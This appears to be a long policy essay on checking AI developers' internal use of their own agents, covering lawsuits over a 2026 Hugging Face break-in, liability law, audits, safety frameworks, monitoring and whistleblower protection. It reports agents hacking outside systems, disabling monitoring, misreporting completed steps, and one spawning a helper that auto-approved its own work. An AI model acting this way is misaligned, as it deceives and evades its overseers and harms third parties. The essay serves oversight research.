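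A developer would also reply that AI is now common and that the incident injured nobody. The claimant could answer the first point by defining the activity more narrowly, since few organisations run models with reduced safeguards that can break into other companies. The second is harder to answer, because damage to data may not count as physical harm.

Liability could also discourage useful tests. Companies run dangerous-capability evaluations partly to find out what a model could do before the public gets it. A company that had to pay for every accident during an evaluation, but expected to avoid liability after release, might test less. Weil's rule would reduce this problem because it also covers deployment, but not if a court applied it only to escaped tests.

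The case for strict liability is plausible for risky cyber tests but weak for most internal uses, such as drafting contracts for the legal department. A court that accepted the argument would have to distinguish between the two, and judges may reasonably prefer to leave that to legislators.

### The lawsuits over the 2026 incidents

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 29 September 2026. CNBC knew of no earlier public case that tried to hold an AI developer responsible in court for what its runaway agents had done (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages, and Hugging Face has not joined the suit.

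California's computer crime law lets the owner of a computer sue for damages. LASST did not own the computers, so it used the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff with an injury of its own seek an injunction against unlawful business practices. LASST says it diverted dozens of hours of staff time to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that this kind of diversion can count as an injury.

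The suit also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, under which a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The complaint, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), describes OpenAI as "both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm". The law applies to a defendant that did any one of the three things, and a company that holds every role can hardly dispute all of them.

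LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, as the computer crime law requires, and this is probably the hardest part of its case. The complaint alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It points out that OpenAI disabled cyber safeguards and gave agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. OpenAI, which calls the suit "completely without merit", can answer that nobody there linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it had ended.

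Hugging Face's reasons for not suing are less obvious. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons". One may be that OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader suit on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. This is close to an argument about carelessness. Neither the unfair competition claim nor the nuisance claim depends on OpenAI having sold the research model.

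California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices it is suing over, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would be only $200,000 per defendant, but it might count them differently. Restitution under the Unfair Competition Law normally returns money that the defendant took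 from someone. Hugging Face did not pay its clean-up costs to OpenAI, so a victory for the state might not cover them.

Four nonprofits have brought a third case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges a long series of incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It too seeks an injunction. None of the three suits is a claim for compensation by someone an agent harmed.

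Other states are investigating. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). A coalition of attorneys general has demanded more transparency. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as "released". That is wrong in the ordinary commercial sense, since OpenAI never intended to release it, and the mistake shows how easily people describe a model as a product when it never was one. Consumer protection law applies more easily where a state can identify misleading statements OpenAI made to the public about safety.

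### Proving a case from the defendant's records

The family in Lyon would find their storage device empty and not know whose agent had emptied it. The three-year period for bringing a claim under the directive starts only when victims know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. This protects people in RubyGems' position, who may wait months for someone to trace an attack. But the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went into service, even if nobody has identified the manufacturer.

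Once the family sues, the developer may hold every useful log. If a separate company had operated the agent, the family could have checked the developer's records against that company's. Article 9 of the directive partly makes up for this. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, and the court can require the defendant to compile it in an understandable form. The court must also protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

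The court must presume that the agent was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, and an agent that deletes strangers' photographs seems comparable. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the family needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

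The presumption about safety rules is less useful against an in-house research agent because few of those rules clearly apply to it. Under one recital, a court could presume a product is defective if it lacks legally required logging. But the AI Act's logging duty applies to hiring tools and not to an agent that only does AI research.

Disclosure also can't recover information that nobody recorded. Boone reports that California alleges OpenAI announced in October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this, a developer could hand over all its logs and the most important hour could still be missing. Under the directive, a court could then find that proof was excessively difficult, but the family would still need enough other evidence to show that its explanation was likely.

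American plaintiffs can demand documents through discovery, but usually only after filing a complaint detailed enough to survive an early challenge. Attorneys general can issue subpoenas before they sue, but they may still receive little. California alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

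### The advantage of a single defendant

A case can be simpler when there is only one possible defendant. If a company bought an AI agent or a hiring tool, the company and the vendor could blame each other, and a claimant might have to pay experts to work out whose mistake caused the harm. A company that built the agent it uses is responsible whether the mistake was in building it or using it, and it can't claim that a customer misused its product.

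A victim may also recover more when the developer and deployer are the same company. In California, defendants who share the fault can each owe all of a victim's economic loss, but only their own percentage of damages for pain and distress. Suppose a jury awards $100,000 for distress and finds a vendor 70 percent at fault and its customer 30 percent. If the vendor is bankrupt, the victim gets only $30,000, from the customer. A single company in both roles would owe the full $100,000.

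If a company that builds and uses its own AI system goes bankrupt, the victim may get nothing. Because the system was never sold, there is no customer to sue, and no second company has a reason to produce the records that would prove the case.

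## Dividing the roles inside the company

A company without an outside customer can partly replace that customer's scrutiny by assigning some of its staff to question the others. Many banks and other large firms do this under the *three lines* model. One team does the work and manages its risks, another sets limits and decides what may go ahead, and internal auditors examine both and report to the board.

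### Builders, approvers and auditors

The logistics company with its own hiring tool could have its engineers build the tool, a compliance officer decide whether recruiters may use it, and an internal auditor test it every year. The auditor could look for errors that the company otherwise has little reason to find, such as the tool's low scores for 500 good candidates among the 10,000 applicants. If the auditor picked 300 applications at random and asked experienced recruiters to assess them without seeing the tool's scores, the sample would include about 15 of those 500, and the auditor might notice what they had in common.

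At a frontier developer, the builders are the researchers who train and deploy a model, and they often use it too. Builders, approvers and auditors all need information, some authority, and pay and career prospects that don't suffer when they raise a problem.

| | Information | Authority | Pay and career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Records of what their agents did, and a known place to send bad news | Permission to pause a run without asking a manager | No lost bonus when a problem they report delays a project |
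| Approvers | Complete test results, including failures, and time to read them | Power to refuse, with a written record if an executive overrules them | A manager outside the research and product teams |
| Auditors | Direct access to logs, staff and incident files | Freedom to choose what to examine and to report to the board unedited | A chief auditor whom the board appoints, pays and can dismiss |

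Auditors normally can't stop a project. They report to the board, so their work helps only if directors read the reports and are willing to overrule the chief executive. Information also has to reach someone with the authority to act on it, which did not happen at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider what auditors at such a company should examine. Auditors could test the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions. Findings about a model go out of date fastest because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards, and the researchers warn that auditing a model may be infeasible while engineers are still changing it rapidly. An auditor of internal use would therefore often do better to check whether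 monitoring alerts work and who can give staff access to a new model.

They also note that an outside firm is more independent than the company's own employees, but that every outsider with access to unreleased models adds a security risk. As a compromise, they propose a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. The EU's Code of Practice leaves this choice to signatories, although they must assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risk and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance at frontier companies went beyond narrow technical matters to the organisation as a whole.

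### What the companies promise

OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets the company's own capability thresholds, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. The governance framework covers released models and "in some cases" internal ones, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. SB 53 is broader, because its clause on internal use mentions evasion of oversight only as an example. If a model obediently helped a malicious employee design a biological weapon, the statute would cover that risk, but OpenAI's wording hardly would.

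The companies also set different thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's highest level, Critical, requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a lower threshold, which a model reaches if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Google DeepMind has one level for progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" (quoted in Pistillo) and another for models that can do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

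Each company judges for itself whether it has crossed its threshold, and that judgement can be open to dispute. For example, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate. That is close to a doubling, but the estimate concerns clearly defined tasks, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities overall. Crossing the threshold would bring Anthropic extra duties.

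| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest threshold for automated AI research | Superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Models able to replace all its researchers, or a doubling of the pace of progress | Models able to do the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost |
| Review before staff use a model | Approval for internal use, where its governance framework applies | 24-hour alignment review, first used for Claude Mythos Preview | Safety case review before large-scale internal use, once a model reaches a research threshold |
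| Monitoring of internal agents | Required for training and tests with tools from GPT-5.6 Sol's level upwards, and for all use of Astra with tools | Goal of logging all critical development work and using AI to analyse the logs | Automated monitoring of models' reasoning, as an approach under study |
| Who signs off | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's internal governance councils |

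The Google DeepMind column is based on the company's September 2025 framework. Meta addressed internal deployment later, in its 2026 framework. Its 2025 framework had thresholds only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons.

Management makes the final decision at OpenAI and, in most cases, at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The group consists of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. A member who also runs a research team would therefore help approve work whose delay could hurt that team.

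Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve a report themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway. This exception is well chosen, because a company competing with other developers will find that argument tempting.

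Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover certain internal models, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may have been using the model for some time by then, so the analysis is a check on a decision that management has already made.

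OpenAI's thresholds had a different weakness. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and by then Astra may already have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The people drafting the new rules therefore knew which model they would restrict and roughly what the company would lose under a strict version.

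### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a review before internal use in unusual detail. With earlier models, staff could use a snapshot as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic saw early signs that Mythos Preview would be much more capable, so it kept the model out of internal coding agents for 24 hours to prevent a misaligned model from damaging the company's systems.

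A small group from the alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents, looked for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. They combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before giving staff access to the model on 24 February 2026.

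The reviewers found no coherent misaligned goals. They did find that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not. Anthropic went ahead, and later acknowledged that the review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring.

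Its explanation is useful for anyone designing such a review. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to occur in very long tasks, which are hard to imitate in automated testing. A small test group also tries fewer things than a whole company, but giving more people access would defeat the purpose of holding the model back. The reviewers also had only a day, so they concentrated on blatant failures.

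A longer review would have helped with the last problem, though it could not have reproduced months of varied work. There was also a weakness in how the review was organised, because research leaders, who had good reason to want the model, decided whether the evidence was sufficient. Giving a security team its own power to refuse would have been closer to the three lines model, although nothing in the published findings suggests that the team would have used it.

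### Monitoring agents at work

A short review misses rare behaviour, so a company also has to monitor its agents after deploying them internally. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued for this in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, first published in April 2025. A carmaker can drive a faulty prototype around its own grounds without endangering pedestrians, but Adler compares an AI company to a biology laboratory that tests pathogens, because a model might escape by exploiting the security code it helped to write.

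At a minimum, Adler wants companies to log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming, and follow up on anything suspicious. As models become more capable, companies would add controls that can intervene while an agent is working. The argument applies even if a company fully trusts its employees, because a model can misbehave while an honest person is using it.

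Companies now divide these roles to some extent. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a common arrangement in which a separate AI model reads transcripts of agents' work and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers. Offline monitoring happens after the agent has acted, so it can reveal a problem but can't prevent the first instance.

Anthropic's offline monitoring found that Mythos Preview and its earlier versions had tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of completions (the model's individual outputs). If a company's agents produced 10 million completions a day, that rate could still mean up to 1,000 attempts daily. In one case, an earlier version took over the role of the person who was supposed to approve its work by starting a second agent and writing a script that pressed the approval key whenever that agent asked for permission.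 Monitoring also caught agents putting confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, and Anthropic then added controls to prevent it.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

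In June, on-call staff let the evaluation continue after an alert. Under the August procedure, they would have had to stop it unless they could rule out a real problem. However, the research team whose work would stop still takes part in the decision.

Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, though the figure varies widely. At that rate, monitoring the agents of the median OpenAI researcher, who used $2,400 of AI a day in October, would cost about $480 a day. If research teams paid for monitoring themselves, they would have a reason to want less of it, so a company should fund it from a budget those teams do not control.

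The monitors are usually AI models too, often from the same company as the agents they check. Some newer ones translate a model's internal activity into text. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team said such tools were becoming the basis of monitors the company already uses, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). METR, reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports, had thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The team's statement shows that specialists inside a company can publicly describe the limits of their own work. It also means that approvers should not treat a lack of alerts as proof that an agent is safe.

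### Proposals for a stronger separation

Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies split control of internal use between two bodies. An internal deployment team would control and monitor the systems day to day, and a separate board would oversee that team. They also proposed that safety frameworks explicitly cover internal use, including tests for scheming, and that companies set internal policies on who may use a system and for what.

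The current frameworks often leave open who is responsible for a model between the end of training and its release. The two bodies would clarify this. But the overseeing board would add little independence if the chief executive chose its members and could replace them. It would need at least some members whose jobs did not depend on the company's management, and the right to take disagreements to the directors.

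In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), Acharya and Delaney argue that unreleased models are a prime target for theft, misuse and sabotage, including by foreign states, and that companies' current defences are probably insufficient. They also think advanced models could one day run unauthorised copies of themselves on company servers, leak their own code, or corrupt the training of their successors. They recommend learning from the strict security of nuclear and biological research, and want the US government to evaluate more internal systems and share intelligence with developers.

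Corrupted training is the strongest reason to separate roles among AI agents as well as people. If copies of one model write the training code, review it and monitor the result, they may all share the same flaw or misaligned goal. A company could use a different model as reviewer and have people check a random sample of its decisions. The human checks would still be important because the two models might have learned similar habits if the company trained both on similar data.

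Security can conflict with oversight. Limiting access to a few trusted researchers makes a model harder to steal, but leaves fewer colleagues who could notice misconduct. Anthropic partly addresses this by sharing its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. They can read the company's reasoning without needing access to the weights, and object if the public version leaves out something important.

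### Three dismissals and two departures

People who check their own employer need some assurance that doing so will not end their careers. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both the company's and the researchers' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

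The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the policies, the messages and the investigation. OpenAI is entitled to protect confidential information, and safety staff could misuse their access like anyone else. But the dismissals could make colleagues more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A researcher who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator less.

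Internal auditors have a partial solution to this problem. If a company needs the board's consent to dismiss its chief auditor, a manager can't quietly remove the auditor for an unwelcome report, and a dismissal for real misconduct is easier to defend. OpenAI and other developers could apply the same rule to senior safety staff and to employees who deal with outside evaluators. Directors would then have to examine the evidence before any dismissal, which would protect both the employee and the company's credibility.

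Two resignations that autumn are weaker evidence about independence. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Digital Market Reports (2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

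Robinson's criticism is more directly relevant to internal checks than Coxon's, because outsiders rely on the reports Robinson's team wrote. Coxon objected to the conduct of the companies as a whole. Neither resignation shows that a company punished someone for raising a concern. Anthropic has a process for staff to report possible violations of its scaling policy, anonymously if they wish, and promises to protect them from retaliation. That process is little help to someone who thinks the company is following the policy but the policy is too weak.

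Such employees can resign and speak publicly, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. But each resignation leaves the company with one fewer internal critic, and the person who resigns loses access to its models and records.

### What SB 53 gives whistleblowers

Legal protection against retaliation is more dependable than a company's own promises, which the company can change. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against *covered employees*, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, these employees need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

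Covered employees can report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally inform officers and directors of the reports each quarter.

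SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out most of the people who work on or around a model. Suppose an engineer who maintains a software service notices agents using it to reach the internet without permission. Such an engineer is likely to be among the first to notice, but SB 53's special protection probably does not apply because responding to catastrophic risk is not the engineer's job. Contractors are not covered either. California's general whistleblower law protects ordinary employees who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency, but an agent's dangerous behaviour may not be illegal. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects contractors and former staff.

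SB 53 also doesn't cover disclosures to outside evaluators, such as METR, or to journalists. A safety researcher who gives METR information that the company considers confidential therefore can't rely on the law's protection, even if the information concerns a catastrophic risk. The law does cover disclosures to the attorney general, who is now suing OpenAI. An OpenAI employee who reports to the attorney general is still protected, but doing so may take more courage because it means giving information to the company's opponent in court.

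### Whether insiders can check their own employer

The best argument for internal checks is that nobody else has comparable information. Anthropic's reviewers could replay a week of real work on Mythos Preview before most of the company had used it. Anthropic's monitors then caught behaviour that an outside evaluator visiting for a few days would probably have missed. Internal staff can also act at once. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, without an order from any regulator. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in mid-August, also without such an order.

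The counterargument is that internal checkers answer to the people they check. As with the hiring tool, this matters much less for faults that harm the company itself, such as an agent that leaks confidential files, than for findings that would delay an important model or help a competitor. OpenAI's pause is encouraging evidence, but it came after a public incident that had already given the company strong reasons to slow down.

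Anthropic's policy illustrates the difficulty. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next risk level. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but it means a commitment designed to bind the company under competitive pressure gave way partly because of that pressure.

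Internal checks can therefore be trusted more to find problems than to decide, on their own, what to do about them. Boards can make those decisions more trustworthy by controlling the careers of auditors and senior safety staff, and by requiring a written explanation whenever management overrules them. The law can also help. SB 53 lets a large developer weaken its framework, but requires it to publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days.

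## How other fields oversee organisations that build and use their own tools

Hospitals, clinical laboratories, banks and government nuclear sites also build tools, use them and expose other people to the results, so they faced the problem of checking their own work long before AI companies did. Lawmakers and regulators tried a different remedy in each field.

| | What the organisation builds and uses | Separation that the authorities added | Position in late 2026 |
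|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals (EU) | Medical devices for their own patients | A regulator with access, and limits on scale and purpose | In force, but the European Commission has proposed dropping two limits |
| Clinical laboratories (US) | Tests that one laboratory designs and runs | Federal review before use | A court struck the rule down in 2025; laboratory inspections remain |
| Banks (US) | Models that estimate risk | A second team that validates each model | Looser guidance since April 2026, which leaves out generative AI |
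| Nuclear sites (US) | Reactors and weapons plants | A separate regulator for commercial reactors, and an outside advisory board for defence sites | The Department of Energy still oversees most of its own sites |

### Medical devices that hospitals make

Hospitals sometimes need a device that nobody sells, such as a surgical guide shaped for children with a rare jaw condition. If a hospital's engineers make one, the hospital is both manufacturer and user. *Health Institution Exemption* (2019), a consultation response from Britain's Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine, says the EU's earlier directives set no conditions for this. Many of the institute's members work in hospitals, yet it argued that patient safety required greater controls.

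Under Article 5(4) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), a medical device that a health institution makes and uses itself counts as put into service, so the law covers it even if it is never sold. The AI Act leaves open whether the same is true of internal models. Article 5(5) of the medical device regulation exempts in-house devices from most of its requirements, but not from the relevant safety and performance requirements. Team-NB, an association of the private bodies that certify medical devices, confirms that none of them would assess an in-house device.

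In return, the hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity or manufacture it on an industrial scale, and it must justify in writing why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It must also work under a quality management system, review its experience with the device and correct any faults.

The hospital must publish a declaration that identifies the device and explains any safety requirement it doesn't fully meet. National authorities can demand further information, inspect the hospital, and restrict the manufacture or use of a particular type of device.

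The main complaint since then has been that the limits are too strict. EFLM, Europe's federation for laboratory medicine, considers the matching article in the EU's regulation on diagnostic tests particularly harmful to testing for rare diseases. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed simpler rules for both kinds of product in December 2025, after an evaluation found unnecessary costs and delays for patients. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* explains that the proposal would let hospitals supply devices to each other and would no longer require them to show that the market offers no equivalent.

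A similar rule for AI would be stricter than current law because the San Francisco company with an unreleased coding agent would have to tell the public that the agent exists and list its known shortcomings, and inspectors could visit. But the condition about equivalent products would hardly restrain a frontier developer, which uses its own model because it is better than anything on sale.

The ban on transfers would not help much either. It protects other hospitals' patients because a surgical guide can injure only someone it touches, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI transferring them to anybody. A limit on industrial-scale production would also have to be redefined, because a developer can start 1,200 copies of an agent in one test, while a hospital would need a workshop to make 1,200 devices. Regulators could base the limit on the number of running copies or on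 computing power.

Stix and colleagues took account of this difference when they reviewed other industries for lessons about internal AI. They looked at medical devices and reactor research, but focused mostly on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, because harm from these is more like harm from AI in how fast, how far and how irreversibly it can spread.

### Laboratory tests in the United States

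A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, for example to look for a rare mutation in a tumour. The laboratory sells the results but not the test itself. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025) says that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long claimed authority over these tests as medical devices but chose not to enforce most of its rules against them. Most of the tests therefore never went through FDA review, while companies that sold test kits to other laboratories had to follow the device rules.

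The FDA became more concerned about this arrangement as the tests became more numerous and complex. It announced in 2010 that it would regulate all of them, drafted a framework in 2014 and then postponed it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it let certain laboratories notify it and then use their own tests without waiting for authorisation. It later reported that some of these tests "proved to have performance problems or to be poorly validated".

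In May 2024 the FDA published a rule that would have ended most of the special treatment over about four years. Laboratories would first have had to report adverse events, then register their tests, and finally submit many of them for review. The rule added only ten words to the FDA's definition of diagnostic products, "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory".

A federal court in Texas struck down the rule on 31 March 2025. It held that the FDA "lacks the authority to regulate laboratory-developed test services", as quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*. The FDA did not appeal, and it deleted the ten words that September (Gonzalez, 2025, *Ten Words We Won’t Miss*).

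Laboratories that develop their own tests are still subject to other oversight. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies and inspects laboratories under a 1988 law, which Congress passed after negligent laboratories harmed patients. CMS looks mainly at how a laboratory works, and much less at whether a test tells doctors anything useful about a disease. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) notes that New York State reviews some tests before laboratories may use them, and that the FDA still regulates test components and some of the software.

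Inspections can be effective when someone tells the inspectors where to look. Theranos, which ran blood tests on machines it had designed, impressed investors and patients for years. In 2015 a former employee complained to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), whose inspectors then found failures at the company's California laboratory that put patients in immediate danger. California's SB 53 gives the state no comparable power to inspect an AI company after an employee reports a problem.

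There is also evidence that laboratories can do good work without FDA review. The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Request for Information; Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Regulations* (2026) cites surveys that found excellent performance by laboratory-developed tests in molecular pathology. In such surveys, an outside organisation sends many laboratories samples with known results and checks their answers. The association represents people who develop these tests, but the method is sound. It works less well for AI agents because, unlike a blood test, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

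Congress may yet decide who should oversee the tests. The *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in May, would declare that the tests are not medical devices and leave their oversight to CMS. From two years after enactment, laboratories could use only tests with "a reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity". Each laboratory would assemble its own evidence and could ask an approved third party to confirm it, though laboratories with the weakest tests would have the least reason to ask. CMS has collected comments on its own rules, and Sundling (2026) warns in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* that it will probably propose to relax them.

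The FDA's defeat is a warning for AI regulators. The agency had used a product law to regulate organisations that kept the product and sold only its output. A regulator that relied on Recital 97 of the AI Act to regulate an internal model would take a similar risk. SB 53 is safer in this respect because it explicitly mentions internal use.

In practice, patients have more protection than people whom an internal agent might harm. A patient knows that a laboratory ran a test, and a doctor who doubts the result can often send a second sample elsewhere. RubyGems, by contrast, did not know for four months whose agents had attacked it.

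### Bank risk models and effective challenge

Banks build many of the models they use to estimate how much they could lose. A bank with a lower estimate can hold less capital or take larger positions, so the traders who use a model may benefit from its errors. In April 2011 US bank regulators issued SR 11-7, guidance on this problem. An opinion piece in American Banker traces the guidance to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks trusted models that underestimated losses and nobody independent challenged the models enough.

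The guidance centres on *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They need the right incentives, technical competence and influence inside the bank. According to the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), another bank regulator's version of the same text, validators should generally be people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until it has fixed them.

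Users are less likely to question a result that favours them, so they can't replace validators. An employer that uses its own hiring tool has the same bias.

### JPMorgan's London Whale

When JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office ran into trouble in January 2012, the bank already had a group to review its models, and SR 11-7 had been issued nine months earlier. The office invested the bank's spare deposits, and its London traders had built up a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies can repay their debts. The trades became known as the "London Whale" because of their size. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated them, described what happened in a letter to bank regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

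The bank measured the portfolio's risk by its *value at risk* (VaR). At 95 percent confidence, VaR is the daily loss that the portfolio should exceed on only about 5 days in 100. For four days in a row that January, the office's VaR exceeded the limit for the entire bank.

The traders could have sold some of their positions, but the office instead pushed through a new VaR model, which its own analyst had developed after the head of trading asked for one that gave lower results. The review group approved the model with questions still open. On its first day in use, the model halved the portfolio's measured risk, although the positions were the same. The traders were then free to buy more, and during the first three months of 2012 the portfolio's notional size (the amount on which its contracts are based) grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

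At the end of February, a different model at the same bank estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a year of severe market stress. One of the office's senior risk managers called the result "garbage". By December the losses had passed $6.2 billion. The close match is partly luck, since the portfolio kept growing after the estimate, but the model did give a good warning before the huge trades of late March.

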